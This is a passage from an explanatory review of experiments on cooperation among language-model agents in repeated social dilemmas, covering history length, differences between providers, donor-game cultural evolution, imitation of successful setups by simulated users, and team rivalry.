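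To separate the length of the history from its content, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation in the Trust Game recovered substantially in all five models tested. The decline therefore occurs because the models react to old defections, which stay visible for much longer when the history is long, and not because of length alone.

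Next, they paired players who saw two rounds of history with players who saw 80. In the Trust Game, Llama-4-Scout cooperated 32.3 per cent of the time with the short history and 4.2 per cent with the long one. When one GPT-OSS-20B player with a short history joined two with long histories in the Public Goods Game, it contributed about 33 percentage points more often than they did. Because all three shared the same pool, its extra contributions left it with about 0.33 points less per round than the others. In Schmid and colleagues' model, by contrast, players with less memory usually won. In the Public Goods Game, however, groups in which all three players had short histories earned 1.22 points each per round, compared with 1.03 for groups with long histories.

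With long histories, the models also used words about trust and cooperation less often in their written reasoning, but used words about risk and betrayal about as often as with short ones. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on forward-looking reasoning from the Public Goods Game to test whether it could prevent the decline. With 80 rounds of history, the model's cooperation rose from 50.3 to 99.9 per cent in that game and to at least 95.9 per cent in the three others. But 98 per cent of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead.

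These experiments isolate the effect of history well, because the model and the rest of the prompt stay the same. They do not show that history harms cooperation more in more capable models. GPT-OSS-120B, the larger version of GPT-OSS-20B, cooperated fully in the prisoner's dilemma with 80 rounds, although cooperation collapsed for both models in the Trust Game.

### Provider, size and generation

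*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven companies in 38 games. The models behaved similarly in competitive and coordination games, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. A model's provider explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation.

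| Company | Models and cooperation rates |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 56.8%, Gemini 3 Pro 56.2% |
| Anthropic | two Haiku models 39.3% and 39.8%, four larger models 69.0% to 71.5% |

These rates contradict the idea that cooperation generally declines as models become more capable. Cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI's small models but rose across Google's. Within OpenAI's GPT-5 series and among Anthropic's models, the larger ones cooperated more. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated about as often with reasoning switched on (26.5 per cent of the time) as with it off (28.5 per cent).

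A model's provider doesn't fully explain how much it cooperates either. OpenAI's and Google's models each span most of the range of cooperation levels, so knowing that either company made a model is little help in predicting its cooperation. Providers also differ in many aspects of data and training, and the study cannot show which of these differences matter.

The rates also don't explain why a model cooperates. In ten-round games with a known end, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9 per cent of first rounds and more than half the time up to round nine, but never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9 per cent of final rounds. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as a goal in itself, but acknowledges that the model may just not apply backward induction. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with Shi and colleagues' Diner's Dilemma, where groups of only Claude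 Opus 4.6 players earned the same payoff as they would have if everyone had always defected.

The newest models in Affonso's study, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, already have successors. Cooperation rates changed so much between earlier versions that the rates in the study are a poor guide to how the successors will play.

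## Populations of language models that imitate success

Users may switch to whatever model and instructions earn other people more, so a model's cooperation rate does not determine whether people will keep using it. In two-player contests between programs written by language models, the cooperative programs usually won. In larger groups, copying success has mostly favoured selfish instructions, although the result depends on group size and on whom each agent competes with.

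### A donor game over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Twelve copies of one model start with 10 units each and play twelve rounds in pairs. In each pair, a donor may give away part of its resources, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Donors become recipients in the next round. The game is meant to test indirect reciprocity, in which an agent helps others because third parties will notice and help it later. A donor sees the share of resources the recipient last gave away, the share that recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

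Vallinder and Hughes write that no two agents meet twice, but some pairs must. The twelve agents alternate roles, so each has only six possible partners for twelve rounds. The prompt gives donors no record of their own earlier dealings with a recipient, which limits the effect of these repeat meetings.

After the last round, the six richest agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, and each adapts those strategies into its own. Vallinder and Hughes ran this process for ten generations, five times with each model. Average resources rose reliably only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They fell in all five GPT-4o runs and showed no clear trend with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

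Differences in generosity lead to much larger differences in resources because gifts keep doubling. If every agent always gave away 20 per cent of what it had, agents would end with 37 units on average. At 50 per cent they would end with 394, and at 80 per cent with about 5,400. These averages are close to the scales on which Vallinder and Hughes (2025), in a shorter version of the paper, plot the runs of GPT-4o (up to 40), Gemini (up to 600) and Claude (up to 6,000).

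The researchers offer three explanations for Claude's improvement. Its first agents were more generous. Its strategies also seemed better at rewarding generosity. In six generations of the best Claude run, the more generous agents were more likely to survive, compared with two generations of the best GPT-4o run. New Claude agents were also often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. One first-generation GPT-4o strategy opened with a gift of 20 per cent, and one from the tenth generation opened with 6 per cent.

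The third explanation is that models tend to make any strategy they rewrite more generous. Cooperation can then increase without selection, even when generosity brings no advantage. Rewriting alone may have caused part of the improvement in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, in which Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) let the prompts of arithmetic-solving agents evolve in a market that punished wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent in the market, and from 38 to 67 per cent in a control condition that removed and copied agents at random, though the second increase was not statistically significant with ten runs. Vallinder and Hughes had no such control, and they acknowledge that they cannot rule out a bias in how new agents rewrite strategies.

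Results also varied a lot among the five Claude runs. Cooperation rose sharply in the three where first-generation agents gave away 50, 53 and 54 per cent on average, and failed in the two that began at 44 and 47 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society cannot recover if it starts below some threshold, but five runs are too few to establish one.

In another version, donors could spend some of their units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's average resources increased, while Gemini's fell sharply because its agents punished in 14 per cent of encounters. Claude's agents punished in only 0.06 per cent, so the punishments themselves can hardly explain the increase, though the threat of punishment or chance might.

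*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) criticises the experiment for relying on a central record of behaviour and on a finite game in which cooperation is not an equilibrium. The second objection is less serious than it sounds, because the agents did not know how many rounds they would play and so could not plan to defect in the last one.

### How users copy successful setups

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied larger groups and let different models compete. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three games of 20 rounds:

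- In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it. Contributions double, and everyone receives an equal share.
- In the collective risk game, a player gives up one unit by cooperating. If at least half the group cooperates, everyone gets two units.
- In the common pool game, players take a modest or a double amount from a resource that regrows. If everyone takes the double amount from a full stock, it is gone for good.

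The experiment has four steps.

1. Each model writes strategies in ordinary language. The prompt asks for a collective strategy, using one of four words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", or for a selfish one, using one of four words such as "opportunistic" or "self-interested".
2. The same model turns each strategy into a program. This produced 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in total.
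3. A population of 512 simulated users plays in random groups of either 4 or 64. The programs see how many others cooperated in each round, but not who they were.
4. Each user compares their payoff with that of a random other user and may copy that user's model and attitude, though not the program itself. Payoffs lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and the chance of copying follows the same formula as in the earlier imitation models. At the standard selection strength of 1, a user copies someone who earned 0.2 more with a probability of 55 per cent.

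The next table shows the results when each user played 16 games per generation. Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible (0 per cent) to the highest (100 per cent).

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of 4: users with a collective setup | 40% | 19% | 54% |
| Groups of 4: welfare | 63% | 57% | 90% |
| Groups of 64: users with a collective setup | 10% | 9% | 20% |
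| Groups of 64: welfare | 4% | 23% | 14% |

Groups of 64 came close to complete defection. Their 23 per cent in the collective risk game is slightly below the 24 per cent that a group of 64 would reach if nobody ever cooperated, so it does not show partial success. The total is lowest when the group misses the threshold by one player, because those who cooperated have then given up their units for nothing.

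Stronger selection generally made collective setups rarer. In public goods groups of 64, their share fell from 23 to 4 per cent when Willis and colleagues raised the selection strength from 0.25 to 4. In small common pool groups, their share also fell, from 61 to 12 per cent, but welfare rose from 83 to 94 per cent because 87 per cent of users ended up with Gemini's selfish setup. The programs from that setup do well together in small groups, so a selfish instruction does not always lead to selfish play.

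### Why group size matters

A single round of the public goods game shows how an agent can earn more than the others in its group while reducing the group's total. If all four players contribute their one unit, each receives 2 and the group earns 8. If one player keeps its unit, the other three contributions double to 6, and each player receives 1.5. The free-rider ends with 2.5, a gain of 0.5, but the other three lose 0.5 each, so the group's total falls to 7.

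A second group has one contributor and three free-riders. The contributor earns 0.5 and each free-rider earns 1.5, so the group's total is 5. Contributors now make up half of the eight players in the two groups, and how that share changes depends on what gets copied.

| What spreads in proportion to payoff | Contributors before | Contributors after |
|---|---|---|
| Individual players | 50% | 42% |
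| Whole groups | 50% | 54% |

Free-riders earn one unit more than contributors in both groups, so copying individuals favours free-riders, but copying whole groups favours contributors because the group with more of them earns more.

The simulated users copy individuals, but selection between groups can still have an effect if cooperative players end up together often enough. Suppose collective players contribute in the first round and continue only as long as everyone else does, while selfish players never contribute. Over 20 rounds, four collective players earn 40 each. A selfish player who joins three collective ones earns 21.5, which is more than the 20.5 they each earn but far less than the 40 earned by each member of a fully collective group.

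Collective players therefore earn more on average once they make up about 30 per cent of a large population if groups of four are formed at random, or about 95 per cent if the groups have 64 members. When half the population is collective, the chance that all of a collective player's partners are also collective is one in eight in a group of four and about one in 10¹⁹ in a group of 64.

More forgiving strategies avoid this problem but allow free-riding. A typical collective program written by GPT-5.4 Mini contributes if at least half the group contributed in the last round, so in a group of 64, up to 32 players can free-ride without consequences. The programs also cannot single out free-riders, because they receive only the number of players who contributed. As in Stewart and Plotkin's games, free-riding is more profitable in larger groups.

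Collective setups seem to succeed in small common pool groups because conditional cooperation pays on average, as in the 20-round example. An earlier version of the paper by Willis and colleagues instead attributes their success to selection between groups. By chance, some groups of four contain only collective players, and users then copy these players because of their high payoffs. If the success depended on a few lucky groups, collective setups should do worse when users play more games, because the luck averages out. But raising the number of games per generation from 4 to 16 made little difference.

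### What changed between versions of the paper

The earlier version had six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and called the selfish attitude "exploitative". It also used a different copying rule, in which the 64 highest earners kept their setups and the others copied in proportion to payoff, with a 10 per cent chance of mutation.

The most reliable result is that groups of 64 ended up mostly selfish and with low welfare, since both versions found it. But the winning model changed between versions. In the earlier version, Claude's exploitative setup was the most common one at the end of 298 of the 300 runs with groups of 64. In the current version, GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish setup has 66 per cent of users in the public goods game and 79 per cent in the collective risk game. In the common pool game, Claude's has 36 per cent and GPT's has 31 per cent.

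Results for small groups also changed. Welfare in public goods groups of four rose from 20 per cent in the earlier version to 63 per cent in the current one. In the common pool game, collective setups won all 100 small-group runs in the earlier version but now share the population almost equally with selfish ones. The models, the prompts and the copying rule all changed together, so comparing the two versions does not show which change was responsible.

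The earlier version also argued that good collective outcomes require capable reasoning models, but that these models also write the most effective exploitative strategies. Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in both versions and lost its lead in two of the three games in the later one, so its earlier dominance is weak evidence that capability has a general effect.

The wording of the instructions matters too. In the common pool game, all three models wrote programs for the word "collective" that were closer to the selfish ones than to those for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". The experiment leaves out communication, brand loyalty and the effort of switching to another model, any of which could slow or redirect imitation among real users.

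### Competing inside the group or across many groups

Cooperation is harder in large groups, but can be easier in a large population of small groups. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, studied a collective risk game for six players who each have 40 units. If the players contribute less than 120 units in total over ten rounds, there is a given probability that they lose everything they kept. The researchers measured what five models earned in mixed groups and calculated which models would spread by imitation.

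When the whole population was a single group of six, imitation favoured the model that contributed least, and groups reached the target less often. In a population of 30 with random groups of six, imitation favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share of 20, provided the risk was moderate or high.

Suppose the risk is 90 per cent, five players contribute 20 units each and the sixth contributes 18, so the group misses its target by 2 units. The sixth player can expect to keep 2.2 units and the others 2.0, which makes the sixth look like the most successful member. But players in groups that reach the target keep 20 each. An imitator that sees only the failed group copies the player who caused the failure, but it is likely to find a better example if it also sees other groups.

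The donor game resembles the single group because its twelve agents compete for six places in the next generation, and every gift makes a rival richer. Claude's rising generosity is therefore more surprising, and there is more reason to suspect that new agents made the strategies more generous when they rewrote them.

Huynh and colleagues also found that the models hardly adapted. Four of the five contributed about a fair share at every risk level above zero, and none consistently chose the most profitable response to fixed partners. Imitation therefore changed how common each habit was but didn't make any agent better at the game. Huynh and colleagues cite related work in which prompts evolved towards defection when selection acted on individuals but stayed cooperative when it acted on groups.

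### Rival teams

Competition between groups can also affect behaviour without any copying, if agents know that they belong to a team. Tonini and Galke (2025) tested this in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* with three small open-weight models: Qwen3 14B, Phi-4 Reasoning and Cogito 14B. The idea comes from a theory that, in humans, repeated interaction and rivalry between groups together produce more cooperation than either does alone.

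Six copies of a model played the repeated prisoner's dilemma under three conditions. In the first, all players met each other and tried to maximise their own scores. In the second, two teams of three played only against each other, and each player tried to maximise its team's score. In the third, all players met each other and tried to maximise both their own scores and their team's. The prompt called the moves "action a" and "action b", and players learned who their opponent was only after the first move. The table gives the cooperation rate over all rounds, followed by the rate for first moves.

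| Model | Repeated play | Team rivalry | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% / 27% | 23% / 26% | 32% / 39% |
| Phi-4 | 21% / 29% | 13% / 29% | 43% / 43% |
| Cogito | 50% / 61% | 59% / 71% | 55% / 65% |

Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the combined condition, mainly with their own teammates. This may follow directly from the instructions. When two teammates cooperate, they add 6 points per round to their team's score, compared with 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. The combined condition has six matches between teammates, and the rivalry condition has none. If Phi-4 cooperated with its rivals 13 per cent of the time in both conditions and all matches were equally long, cooperating with teammates 88 per cent of the time would account for the whole increase in its cooperation.

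The first moves are more interesting because players made them before learning whether they faced a teammate. But two of a player's five possible opponents were teammates, which gave it a reason to cooperate more. The margins of error for first moves also overlap between conditions for all three models. Tonini and Galke call these moves one-shot cooperation, but the match could continue afterwards, so a player might have cooperated to get cooperation in return.

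Cogito cooperated more than the other two models in every condition but did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game. Tonini and Galke suggest that its cooperation reflects a built-in tendency more than strategic reasoning.

The tournament had only five repetitions per condition and did not let successful agents or teams spread. The paper's payoff table also does not match the payoffs in the prompt. Tonini and Galke did not compare final scores, because players could leave matches early and so played different numbers of rounds. The results therefore cannot show whether the more cooperative teams would have won.
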